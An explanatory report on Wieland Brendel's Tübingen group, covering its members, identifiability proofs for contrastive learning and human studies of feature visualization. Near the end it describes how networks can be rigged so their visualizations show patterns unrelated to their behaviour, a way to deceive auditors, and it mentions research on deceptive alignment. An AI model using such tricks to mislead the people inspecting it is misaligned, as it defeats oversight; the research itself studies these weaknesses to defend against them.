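# Wieland Brendel's Robust Machine Learning group: members, research and influence

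## The group, its members and where they work now

The Robust Machine Learning group in Tübingen, Germany, studies how artificial neural networks process images and why the results differ from human perception. Wieland Brendel, a physicist and computational neuroscientist by training, has led it since 2020. Its members work mainly on computer vision and, more recently, on language models. They combine mathematical proofs with experiments on human volunteers and tests of trained networks. The group began in Matthias Bethge's laboratory at the University of Tübingen and now belongs to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an AI research institute.

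### Shortcuts, representations and unfamiliar inputs

Developers train an image recognition network on photographs labeled with the right answers. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its answers match the labels. This procedure rewards any pattern that yields the right answer, even one unrelated to the object. If the cows in the training photographs mostly stand on grass, a network can score well by detecting grass.

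Shortcut learning means solving a task by using a statistical regularity that happens to work on the training data, instead of the structure that matters. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen puts this idea at the centre of the group's work in *Robust Machine Learning*. A well-known case comes from 2019 experiments by Robert Geirhos, Brendel and others. Networks shown pictures that combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant were biased towards the texture, although researchers had supposed that networks recognise an object by assembling its parts. Sharma (2024) uses the case as a warning in *Towards Disentangled Representation Learning in Practice*, a Tübingen doctoral thesis.

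A network's representation is the set of numbers into which it turns an input before giving its answer. A representation can be good for one task and useless for another. To name the object in a photograph, a network needs a representation that makes the kind of object easy to identify, but it doesn't need the object's position. A self-driving car needs both. Sharma and colleagues found that common ways of training on unlabelled images preserve the kind of object but tend to discard position, hue and rotation.

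Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization means performing well on inputs that differ systematically from the training data, such as a cow on a beach. Shortcuts matter most on these inputs. On familiar photographs, a grass detector and a cow detector give nearly the same answers, so they get similar scores on an ordinary test. Their answers differ only when the usual link between cows and grass breaks, which is why much of the group's experimental work uses strange or deliberately altered images.

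In *Research Overview*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems divides the group's research into two parts. In the first, the group looks for differences between human and machine vision. It studies which statistical patterns current models exploit, and how their behaviour departs from people's when the objects are new or the context is unusual. In the second, it tries to close those gaps with richer training signals, new architectures and theory about when a model can extract the rules behind its data. As an example of the gap, the institute says a person learns to drive safely within a few thousand kilometres, while a machine needs billions.

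The group's descriptions of itself make the role of shortcuts in this gap sound more settled than it is. The ELLIS Institute description calls shortcut learning "the core reason" why networks fail under tiny perturbations, generalise badly and need so much data. The Max Planck Institute description calls the reliance on shortcuts "a root cause", which is easier to defend. A shortcut directly explains why a network fails when the background changes, but less obviously why it needed so many examples.

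The group's research has also widened beyond vision. Its website, Brendel Lab, now lists four scientific themes: how information moves through a network, when learning systems generalise, how to connect vision with language and action, and how human and machine cognition compare. The group works on the last of these with Bethge and Felix Wichmann, a vision scientist in Tübingen.

### From Bethge's laboratory to the ELLIS Institute

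Brendel came to machine learning from neuroscience. He received a diploma in physics from Regensburg in 2010 and a doctorate in computational neuroscience from the École normale supérieure in Paris in 2014, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen. He then joined Bethge's group as a postdoctoral researcher. Bethge is professor of computational neuroscience and machine learning at the university and directs the Tübingen AI Center, where Brendel became a principal investigator and team lead in 2018.

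The group has had its present name since 2020, when Brendel became an Emmy Noether group leader. The German Research Foundation's Emmy Noether programme funds early-career scientists to run their own groups. In May 2022 Brendel moved to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also in Tübingen, as an independent group leader. Since September 2023 he has held a fellowship at the ELLIS Institute with an endowment from the Hector foundation. ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, is a network of AI researchers across Europe.

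Work from the years in Bethge's laboratory already compared machines with people. In *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They argued that even on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits and one of the simplest test sets in the field, the best defences fell far short of human robustness. Their own system learns a separate generative model for each digit and classifies an image by finding the digit whose model best accounts for it.

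To test this system fairly, they designed one attack that exploits its particular structure and another that changes as few pixels as possible. In the later version, *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2019), Schott and colleagues reported state-of-the-art robustness whether they measured the alteration by the number of pixels changed, the overall size of the change or the largest change to any one pixel. Most of the images that still fooled the system had also moved towards the point where a person would see something between the original digit and the system's wrong answer, so its errors had become more like human errors. But the system only had to model ten digits, and a good generative model for every kind of object in a photograph is much harder to build. Brendel and Bethge shared the senior authorship.

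Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, supported both Brendel and Bethge. It recommended $590,000 over three years to the University of Tübingen for early-career research by Brendel on robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". It recommended a parallel grant of $575,000 for research led by Bethge on adversarial robustness, for the same stated purpose. Open Philanthropy placed both grants in its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI, which reflects its own reasons for giving and is not evidence of what Brendel or Bethge think about those risks.

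Brendel also co-founded the Bundeswettbewerb für Künstliche Intelligenz, a national AI competition for school students, and a visual quality control company now called maddox.ai. The group also develops spin-off projects, including robotics for sustainable agriculture.

### Members and shared supervision

The ELLIS Institute lists 17 people in the group besides Brendel. Nine are doctoral students: Jens Beißwenger, Jack Brady, Manuel de Prada Corral, Attila Juhos, Fanfei Li, Wenxuan Ma, Anna Manasyan, Abhinav Menon and Jana Zeller. The others are a postdoctoral researcher, a research coordinator, five research and software engineers, and Thomas Klein, who leads a group for adaptive learning. The list does not include everyone who works with Brendel. Patrik Reizinger, for instance, describes himself as a final-year student in the group but is not listed.

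The table covers nine people from the group and its surroundings whose research is central to its output, together with Geirhos, a close collaborator.

| Researcher | Supervisors, or senior colleagues where marked | Thesis or main subject | Latest position on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roland Zimmermann | Brendel | How neural networks represent the world (thesis, 2024) | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind |
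| Thaddäus Wiedemer | Brendel, Bethge | Generalization and data curation in vision and language models | Research scientist, Google DeepMind |
| Prasanna Mayilvahanan | Brendel, Bethge (co-authors) | Effects of training data on generalization | First author of a 2026 paper with Brendel |
| Patrik Reizinger | Brendel, Huszár, Bethge, Schölkopf | Theory of representation learning; compositionality in language models | Final-year doctoral student, spring 2026 |
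| Jack Brady | Brendel, Kipf | Mathematical theory of compositional generalization | Doctoral student, ELLIS Institute |
| Evgenia Rusak | Bringmann, Brendel | Robustness to changes in the data | Doctoral student, about 2024 |
| Lukas Schott | Brendel, Bethge (senior authors) | Robust classification and structured representations | First author of a 2022 paper with Brendel |
| Judy Borowski | Bethge (thesis examiner) | Machine vision and human psychophysics (thesis, 2022) | Doctorate, Tübingen, 2022 |
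| Thomas Klein | Brendel, Wichmann (co-authors) | Behavioural comparison of people and networks | Group lead, ELLIS Institute |
| Robert Geirhos | Wichmann, Bethge, Brendel | Why networks see the world as they do | Senior research scientist, Google DeepMind |

Shared supervision is normal in Tübingen, partly because Max Planck institutes do not award degrees. A student who does research at one takes the doctorate at a university and may well have a supervisor in each place. One doctoral school, the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS), connects the Max Planck Institute with nearby universities. Rusak's supervisors were Oliver Bringmann at the university and Brendel at the institute. Wiedemer also belonged to IMPRS-IS, with Brendel and Bethge as supervisors.

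ELLIS doctorates can pair hosts in different countries. ELLIS describes one from outside the group in *Learning Meaningful Object Representations*. The primary host is Ingmar Posner at Oxford, and the host for the six-month exchange is Bernhard Schölkopf in Tübingen, a causality specialist whose name recurs in the group's papers. Brady is an ELLIS student under Brendel and Thomas Kipf, according to the project page for Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues' *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023). Zeller belongs to both ELLIS and a joint centre of ETH Zurich and the Max Planck Society, and ELLIS Tübingen lists Brendel and Ryan Cotterell as her supervisors.

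Reizinger has the longest list of supervisors. In *Casual Causality*, Reizinger names Brendel, Ferenc Huszár, Bethge and Schölkopf, and also mentions belonging to both doctoral schools and spending time in Cambridge and at two Canadian institutes. The list doesn't show how much each supervisor contributed or who met Reizinger every week, but it does show that Reizinger's results cannot be credited to Brendel's group alone.

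The theses also reflect both parts of the research programme. Borowski (2022), in *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics*, compared networks with people directly and then tested how much an explanation method helps human observers. One methodological lesson is that the result of such a comparison can depend on how closely the researcher matches the conditions for people and machines. Zimmermann (2024), in *Understanding machine perception*, asked how networks represent the world. Reizinger starts from the complaint that existing machine learning theory cannot explain the most interesting and useful properties of deep networks.

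### Careers after Tübingen

Three of the ten researchers in the table now work at Google DeepMind. Zimmermann is on its AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety and Alignment team. He currently works on testing for and countering deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, his doctorate with Brendel covered interpretability, robustness and learning theory.

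The other two, Geirhos and Wiedemer, work on generative video models. Geirhos is based in Zürich and describes his aim as solving visual intelligence with models such as Google's Veo 3. From June to November 2025, Wiedemer was a student researcher at DeepMind, advised by Geirhos and Priyank Jaini, and tested what video models can do beyond the tasks they were trained for. According to Wiedemer's *Publications*, Wiedemer is first author and Geirhos last author of the resulting paper, *Video Models Are Zero-Shot Learners and Reasoners*. Brendel is not an author. Wiedemer later joined DeepMind in Zürich as a research scientist while finishing the doctorate, according to the homepage *Thaddäus Wiedemer*.

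Geirhos worked with Brendel and Bethge as a doctoral student and later advised one of their students. Such links are easy to document, but it is harder to tell from a career whether ideas were passed on too. Wiedemer describes the theme of the doctorate as learning robust representations and the new subject as reasoning with video. The two are related, but many people in the field share the newer interest.

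Researchers from Tübingen have gone to Meta as well as DeepMind. From December 2022 to April 2023, Rusak was an intern at FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory, working with Ari Morcos and Kamalika Chaudhuri on selecting training data for models of images and text. The internship led to a 2024 paper on removing redundant examples from web-scale datasets, whose authors include Rusak, Brendel, Morcos and Chaudhuri. Geirhos had also worked with Morcos at FAIR, in 2021. After leaving Tübingen, Geirhos and Zimmermann, whose thesis dates from 2024, wrote a 2025 paper with Li, Klein and Brendel on a test set of unfamiliar images.

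Reizinger has meanwhile started working on the use of AI in research. He argues that AI can fundamentally transform science, and he has built a collection of tools for AI-assisted research and a 2,525-entry benchmark for detecting invented citations.

The group's public descriptions of its work make only modest reference to AI risk. Brendel Lab lists safety, along with debugging, among several uses for reliable explanations of a network's decisions. According to his MATS profile, Zimmermann is interested in understanding AI systems and their training in order to increase trust and safety. These research aims do not include an estimate of how dangerous advanced AI will be, and one cannot be inferred from a job on a safety team.

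### Ties to Bethge and Schölkopf

Brendel's publications give a rough measure of how far the group has moved from the laboratory where it began. ML Anthology, an index of machine learning papers, lists 74 items under *Brendel, Wieland* up to mid-2026. Forty-eight remain after excluding two that predate Brendel's papers with Bethge and 24 workshop papers, many of which would be counted twice because they are early versions of conference papers in the same list.

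| Years of publication | Papers | With Bethge | With Schölkopf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | 18 | 15 (83%) | 1 (6%) |
| 2022 to mid-2026 | 30 | 9 (30%) | 6 (20%) |

Bethge's share fell steeply, mostly because the number of papers Brendel published without him rose from 3 to 21. The index is slightly incomplete, since it lacks a 2023 article in *PLOS Computational Biology* with both Brendel and Bethge that Rusak includes in *Publications (Machine Learning)*. Adding it makes the later figure 10 of 31, which hardly changes the share. The dates are also only a rough guide to when people worked together, since a paper from early 2022 reports research from before Brendel moved to the Max Planck Institute.

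Much of the remaining collaboration involves joint students. Wiedemer is an author of six of the nine later papers with Bethge, and Reizinger of four of the six with Schölkopf. The link between the groups could therefore weaken quickly once those students leave.

Co-authorship doesn't show who had an idea or who did the work. Sharma's thesis, which Brendel examined with the computer vision researcher Andreas Geiger, illustrates this unusually clearly by describing the division of labour on three papers from 2021. For *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding*, Bethge had repeatedly proposed the underlying idea to the laboratory and supervised the theoretical analysis, while Brendel helped prove the main theorem. For *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Brendel started the project and derived the theory with Zimmermann and Steffen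 Schneider. Bethge's only specific contribution listed is feedback on a dataset, though he and Brendel are marked as equal contributors as the paper's last authors. For *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, Sharma describes individual tasks only for the three first authors and covers Brendel and Schölkopf with a general statement that everyone contributed to the final product.

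## Proofs about what a network can learn from data

If shortcuts arise because training rewards any pattern that works, one remedy is to find training tasks that a network can only solve by recovering how its data was generated. Several members of the group try to prove that such tasks exist. Their proofs use a simple model of an image, in which a few hidden quantities, the latent factors, describe the scene. These might be an object's position, its colour and the direction of the light. A fixed but unknown process, the generator, turns these factors into pixels, and a network called an encoder turns the pixels back into numbers. The latent factors are identifiable if every encoder that solves the training task perfectly must recover them, up to a stated ambiguity such as a rotation.

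Recovering the true factors from images alone is impossible without further assumptions. If the factors are scrambled by a reversible rule, a generator that first unscrambles them produces exactly the same images, so no number of images is enough to tell which version is true. Every theorem in this area therefore depends on its assumptions about the factors or the generator.

Ideally, an encoder that recovers the true factors represents the cow separately from the grass, so a classifier built on top can use the cow and ignore the grass. Identifiability makes available the information a classifier needs to avoid shortcuts, but nothing forces the classifier to use it, so the classifier can still rely on the grass.

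### Why contrastive learning can recover the factors

Contrastive learning trains a network without labels. Developers typically make two altered copies of a photograph, for instance by cropping it or changing its colours, and train the network to give the copies similar representations and unrelated photographs dissimilar ones. In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) sought to explain why the resulting representations are useful for so many tasks. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the network learns to invert the process that generated the data.

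The proof assumes that the latent factors of an image form a point z on a sphere of radius 1, in any number of dimensions, and that all points on the sphere are equally likely. The related image has its own point z̃, with a probability density proportional to e^(κ z·z̃). The dot product z·z̃ is the cosine of the angle between the two points, so points closer to z are more likely, and a larger κ makes related images cluster more tightly. The generator must also turn different points into different images.

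Write f for the encoder, x for an image, x̃ for its partner and xᵢ for the unrelated images. Training minimizes the average of this loss, known as InfoNCE:

−log [ e^(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) / ( e^(f(x)·f(x̃)/τ) + Σᵢ e^(f(x)·f(xᵢ)/τ) ) ]

The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the true partner among the candidate images, and τ is a constant that scales the similarities. Suppose there is one unrelated image and τ is 1. If the dot product is 0.9 for the partner and −0.2 for the unrelated image, the loss is about 0.29. If the two dot products are equal, the loss is 0.69, the same as for random guessing between the two images.

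The proof begins by letting the number of unrelated images grow without limit. Because all points on the sphere are equally likely, the sum in the denominator then behaves like an average over the whole sphere. The fraction becomes the network's predicted probability distribution for the partner's location, which is proportional to e^(h(z)·h(z̃)/τ), where h is the generator followed by the encoder. Apart from constants, the loss is now the cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and the predicted one, which is smallest when the two match. Two exponentials of this kind match for every pair only if their exponents do, so h(z)·h(z̃) = τκ z·z̃. An encoder that reaches the minimum therefore preserves every similarity between latent points, up to a fixed scale.

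If h preserves all similarities, it must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Perpendicular axes through the sphere have dot products of zero, so h must send them to axes that are also perpendicular. A point's dot products with the axes fix its position, and h preserves those dot products, so every point keeps its position relative to the new axes.

A rotation loses no information, but it can mix the factors. If the factors are size and brightness, one output of the network might be their sum and the other their difference. A linear readout, which takes weighted sums of the outputs, can separate the factors, so the mixing is harmless for most later tasks. Guaranteeing that each output stands for one factor requires stronger assumptions. Zimmermann and colleagues proved this guarantee for factors that fill a box instead of a sphere, provided that the loss uses the right measure of distance.

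They tested the theorem with ten artificial factors and a random network as the generator. A linear readout of the trained encoder explained 99.4% of the variance in the true factors, compared with 67% for a linear readout of the raw data. This score mostly stayed above 98% when they broke the assumptions about the distributions. Recovering the factors one by one was less reliable. The score for matching single outputs to single factors fell as low as 44% in an unbounded space with normally distributed pairs. Recovery also dropped sharply when the data as a whole clustered more tightly than the related pairs, since related pairs are then no more similar than unrelated ones.

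Ordinary classification can have the same effect. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each class has a centre on the sphere and that its images scatter around that centre as partners do above. If there are enough classes and their centres are spread out enough, an encoder and linear classifier that minimize the standard cross-entropy loss recover the latent factors up to a linear transformation, including factors not described by the labels. In simulations, recovery was 99.8% with five factors but 82.1% with twenty, and it fell to 65.5% when the images of each class lay very close together.

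Reizinger and colleagues also examined networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They could usually predict features that human annotators had marked, such as shape and texture, from the networks' representations at well above chance. They suggest that because the representations contain shape information, standard training may reduce shortcut learning. This doesn't follow, because a network can represent an object's shape and still classify it by its texture.

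### Recovering objects and handling new combinations

The theorems so far treat the factors of a scene as one list. An object-centric representation divides the list into slots, one for each object. In *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues gave two conditions on the generator under which a network can learn this division without labels.

One condition, which they call compositionality, is that each pixel depends on at most one object. The other, irreducibility, prevents a slot from holding what people would regard as two objects. An object is irreducible if, however one divides its pixels into two groups, the whole can change in fewer independent ways than the sum for the two groups. For example, suppose a ball is described by its horizontal position, size and brightness. Small changes to these three numbers can alter the pixels in each half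 of the ball in three independent ways. The whole ball can also change in only three ways, not six, because both halves depend on the same numbers. Two separate balls can change in six ways, so together they don't count as one irreducible object.

A network then recovers each object in a separate slot if it loses no information and its decoder, which turns slots back into pixels, also lets each pixel depend on at most one slot. The proof is by contradiction. If one slot described pixels from two objects, storing everything about those pixels would take more room than one object needs, and the remaining slots could not hold the rest of the scene. Moving some of the information to another slot would make a pixel depend on two slots, which the decoder doesn't allow.

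This theorem allows objects to be correlated, as knives and forks are, but every combination of objects must have some chance of appearing in the training data. Compositional generalization, which means handling combinations that never appear, needs a further argument. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023) proved in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* that a network can do this if its decoder has a suitable structure and its encoder stays consistent with its decoder.

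An additive decoder is a simple example of such a structure. It draws each object separately and adds the pixel values. In a scene with two objects, each in state a or b, f(a,b) denotes the image with the first object in state a and the second in state b. The training data contain every combination except (b,b). The table gives the pixel values for a three-pixel image. Both objects can affect pixel 3, so the last two columns compare its value when the objects are added with its value when the first hides the second.

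| State of object 1 | State of object 2 | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3, objects add | Pixel 3, object 1 hides object 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | a | 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| a | b | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| b | b (never seen) | 3 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

If the objects' brightnesses add, the three familiar images determine the fourth: f(b,b) = f(a,b) + f(b,a) − f(a,a). For pixel 3 this gives 3 + 4 − 0 = 7. With occlusion the true value is 4, because the first object covers the second, so the formula is too high by 3, the brightness of the hidden object. The three training images are identical in both cases, so training on them cannot show which rule applies to the fourth. The answer has to come from an assumption built into the decoder.

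Even with a correct decoder, the encoder may infer the wrong slots from an image of (b,b), because it was never trained on one. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore enforce consistency between encoder and decoder. They recombine familiar slots, render the result with the decoder, and train the encoder to recover the recombined slots from that image.

In the 2025 paper "Interaction Asymmetry", Brady and others proposed a principle of the same name that relaxes the additive rule. Factors within one object may interact in any way, but factors of different objects may interact only up to a fixed degree. Mathematically, the image is the sum of one unrestricted function per object and a polynomial of limited degree that can mix objects. Additive decoders are the special case without mixing terms.

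With this extra freedom, the proof needs factors that vary continuously, because it relies on the fact that a polynomial's values over even a small region determine it everywhere. In the example above, a term that subtracts 3 when both objects are in state b would describe the occlusion exactly, but three isolated images are not enough to determine the 3. Real occlusion is also hard to approximate with a low-degree polynomial, because a pixel switches abruptly from one object to another.

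### Whether perception needs a decoder

All these results on new combinations constrain a decoder, but today's most successful vision models have only an encoder. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception* that constraining an encoder directly is generally infeasible.

The constraint on a decoder has the same form everywhere. In the additive case, changing one object must not alter the effect of changing another, and a developer can impose this even on combinations of objects that the network has never seen. The corresponding constraint on an encoder applies only along the surface that real images form within the space of all possible pixel values, and the shape of that surface is unknown for unseen combinations.

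The theorem behind this argument applies when the number of pixel values in an image is at least the cube of the number of latent factors. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, which allows up to 53 factors. Under this condition, an encoder that correctly inverts some permitted generator can have almost any first derivatives and any second derivatives at a given image. Developers therefore cannot tell good encoders from bad ones by looking only at how they respond to small changes in the pixels.

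The experiments used realistic computer-generated pictures of 32 kinds of animal against 10 kinds of background. All the networks scored about 99.8% on familiar combinations. On new combinations, encoders with no pretraining or only ImageNet pretraining did poorly, while those with much larger-scale pretraining, such as Google's SigLIP2, did well. Adding labels also helped.

Brady and colleagues then used the decoder in two ways. In replay, the encoder trains on new combinations that the decoder has drawn. In search, the system starts from the encoder's answer and adjusts the slots until the decoder reproduces the image. Replay substantially improved every encoder's accuracy on new pairings, and search improved it further. For new pairings of animal and texture, replay was impossible because the slots didn't separate the two, but search still helped.

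In a third test, with new pairs of animals that never overlapped, ordinary encoders were nearly perfect without any of this, which shows that a network can sometimes generalize without using a decoder. Despite their paper's assertive title, Brady and colleagues acknowledged that an encoder might happen to generalize well. They found no general way to guarantee it, and that finding covers only generators of the kind that interaction asymmetry allows.

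The paper's title is now a question, *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, which suits the evidence better. The ICML 2026 listing still uses the earlier title, *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*. The listing's abstract draws the same conclusion as the full text under that title, but credits improvements in encoders only to large-scale pretraining and not also to added supervision. The comparison with children's efficient learning motivates the work, but none of the experiments measures it.

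### Where the assumptions meet real training

Several of the strongest doubts about these theorems come from the group itself. In *InfoNCE*, Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024) pointed out that the 2021 theorem requires all factors to vary equally between related images. They don't in real training, where cropping a photograph to a small patch changes an object's position drastically but not the kind of object. In simulations with unequal variation, standard training lost the strongly varying factors almost completely. This helps explain why networks trained on altered copies of images tend to discard position and hue.

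Rusak and colleagues proposed a loss, AnInfoNCE, which learns a separate weight for each dimension of the representation. They proved that it recovers the factors even when the factors vary unequally. On artificial images of digits with ten factors, it recovered 99.7% of the variance, compared with 77.4% for the standard loss.

The result was less favorable on photographs. Their true factors are unknown, so the researchers tested whether a readout could identify which alterations an image had undergone, a task where chance accuracy is 50%.

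| Dataset | Loss | Detecting alterations | Naming the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | InfoNCE | 57.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | AnInfoNCE | 80.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 79.3% | 59.0% |

The new loss retained more information but made the networks worse at classifying objects. Rusak and colleagues traced this mainly to how the images were altered. On computer-generated scenes, where they could create related images by changing the true factors, AnInfoNCE recovered far more of those factors and classification stayed perfect. When they altered the finished images instead, classification fell from 100% to 84%. Combinations of crops and colour changes apparently move the latent factors in ways the theorem doesn't cover. The theorem also describes the output of the final layer, but developers usually discard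 a network's last layers after contrastive training.

Other gaps affect the whole approach. The theorems describe encoders that reach the exact minimum of the loss, which actual training doesn't guarantee. Reizinger and colleagues note that an object's orientation doesn't fit on the kind of sphere they assume, because the set of all possible orientations has a different topology, or overall shape. They also want tests on realistic images whose latent factors are all recorded, which in practice means rendered scenes.

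Standard metrics can misjudge how well an encoder recovers the factors, even when those factors are known. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), including Brendel and Reizinger, tested these metrics on artificial encoders whose correct scores they knew in advance. One metric, MCC, pairs each factor with the output that correlates with it best. When the factors were strongly correlated, it gave scores of up to 0.97 to encoders that mixed them together. Another, DCI-D, checks whether each output represents only one factor. It gave a perfect score when nine of ten factors were missing, and it scored correct encoders too low when the factors were correlated.

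Even a random representation can have an MCC well above zero. Its expected score grows roughly as √(2 log m / n), where m is the number of outputs and n the number of samples. With 1,000 outputs and 100 samples, that is about 0.37. R², the share of variance that a linear readout explains, was the most reliable metric, but it does not show whether the factors are separate or mixed.

None of the metrics could detect whether a missing factor was redundant. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Two physical laws connect them, so temperature and current determine the rest. An encoder that keeps only those two loses no information, but a metric that requires four separate factors scores it as incomplete.

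These findings don't overturn the results of the main 2021 simulations, which used R² and had as many outputs as factors. They are a bigger problem for claims about large pretrained networks, which have thousands of outputs and unknown, probably correlated factors.

### Use in neuroscience and interpretability

Even the clearest examples of these ideas reaching other fields involve people who worked on the original proofs. Steffen Schneider, who co-authored the 2021 theorem, is also first author of CEBRA, a neuroscience method that uses contrastive learning to find simple structure in recordings of brain activity and behaviour, so CEBRA is weak evidence of influence on outsiders. Influence ran in both directions in the theory of additive decoders. Sébastien Lachapelle and others published their own analysis in 2023, and Lachapelle then joined Brady on the interaction asymmetry paper.

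Identifiability also features in the debate about how to interpret language models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often draw stronger conclusions about a model's inner workings than their evidence allows. The lead author works at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, but Brendel and Reizinger are co-authors, so this too is a collaboration rather than independent use.

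Their argument rests on a distinction between three kinds of causal question, illustrated by a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests. A researcher might find that some internal activity predicts refusal, but this is a correlation, and an earlier part of the network could be causing both. If changing the activity makes the model refuse more often, the researcher has shown that the activity affects refusal on the prompts tested, but not that it is the only mechanism or that the change would work against new attacks. The third question, whether the change would have stopped a particular harmful answer, needs even stronger evidence.

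Interpretability methods can work without such guarantees. Researchers have made models refuse requests by adjusting their internal activity, and concepts extracted from a chess program have helped grandmasters improve. Joshi and colleagues accept these successes but point to others that didn't last, such as circuits that seemed to explain a behaviour until the inputs changed. They think theory helps predict when a success will carry over.

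They apply this to sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that describes a model's internal activity as a long list of features, with only a few active at a time. Features that people can interpret may not be the only possible description, and automatic interpretability scores can be high even for random structure. A variant that learns from pairs of texts has an identifiability guarantee, but only for concepts that vary separately in those pairs. If sentiment and topic always change together, for example, the method cannot separate them.

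## Experiments with human observers

The group runs psychophysics experiments, which measure what human observers can perceive or predict under controlled conditions. Some test whether explanations of single units, the individual channels or neurons inside a network, help people predict the network's behaviour. Others compare the mistakes that people and networks make on the same images.

### Whether visualizations help people

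Researchers often use feature visualization to find out what a unit detects. They start with random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels so that the unit responds more strongly. The raw results look noisy, so they add constraints that make the images look more natural.

Advocates claim that the finished image isolates what causes the unit to respond, which is hard to do with photographs. Dog eyes usually appear in dog faces, so photographs that activate a unit may not show whether it responds to the eyes or the face, while a synthetic image could show an eye alone.

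In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how well such images help people predict what activates a unit. One side of the screen shows nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, and the other side shows nine that activate it very weakly. Two new photographs appear in the middle. The participant clicks on the one that should activate the unit more, gives a confidence level from 1 to 3, and then sees the correct answer. Guessing would be right half the time. The references are either synthetic images or photographs, and Borowski and colleagues had intended the photographs only as a simple baseline.

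In the first experiment, ten people familiar with image networks each completed 45 trials with synthetic reference images and 45 with photographs. They chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs. They were also more confident and about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to chance.

Borowski and colleagues' second experiment varied the number of references and had 23 participants, ten of them experts. Each participant completed 20 trials for every combination of image type and layout. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. With all 18 references, it rose to 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and choosing units known for their clear visualizations made little difference.

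The explanations are meant to tell people how a unit behaves on natural images, so it is reasonable to use photographs as the two candidates, even though this may favor photographs as explanations. A bigger limitation is that the candidates came from the extremes of each unit's range, which made the task as easy as possible. The accuracies are therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical level of understanding.

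This task also left the causal claim untested, because a participant can match images by their general resemblance without knowing which part matters. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested it in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different area. One patch reduced the unit's response as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. If a unit responds to dog eyes, for example, the right choice is the copy in which the eye is visible.

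The study collected more than 12,000 trials from 323 crowd workers and two experts. Accuracy was 60% without references and about 67% with visualizations. Photographs, blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and visualizations all gave 66% to 67%. Always choosing the copy whose patch covers the less varied area, without considering the unit, gave 63%. The experts, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowd workers, so misunderstanding or lack of effort probably doesn't explain the low scores.

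### Visualizations unrelated to normal processing

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that a unit's visualization doesn't have to reflect its behaviour at all. They built networks in which the two are unrelated.

Their first method starts with one unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to donuts. They add a small classifier that is 99.5% accurate at distinguishing photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualization. A new unit then passes on the feather signal for photographs and the donut signal for synthetic images. Visualizing this unit produces a donut, although on photographs the unit responds only to feathers. Manipulating the whole last layer in this way lowered the network's accuracy on ImageNet only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change, the visualizations could show any pattern, such as the Mona Lisa.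 A second method, which needed no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer nearly identical visualizations without changing the network's accuracy.

A company could use such a trick to deceive an auditor, but most networks are not rigged, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an ordinary one. They compared its response to photographs of a class with its response to the visualization for that class. Judging by which units were activated, a visualization of a cat resembled cat photographs no more than unrelated photographs did in the first two thirds of the layers. The similarity increased only in the last third. The test covered one visualization method and the final units of one network, but it suggests that the problem can arise without deliberate manipulation.

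Better image synthesis would not be enough, because feature visualization can at best find the images with the highest and lowest activation. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, someone who guesses 0.5 for every image is never wrong by more than 0.5. Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing the two extreme images cannot guarantee a smaller maximum error, because another unit could have the same extremes but behave very differently in between. This remains true even if one knows that the unit belongs to a trained neural network. A guarantee requires much stronger knowledge, for instance that the activation depends linearly on a single input number.

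The theorem concerns the worst case, so it is compatible with the 82% accuracy in the first experiment. Visualizations can help with many units even though nobody can be sure they will help with a particular one.

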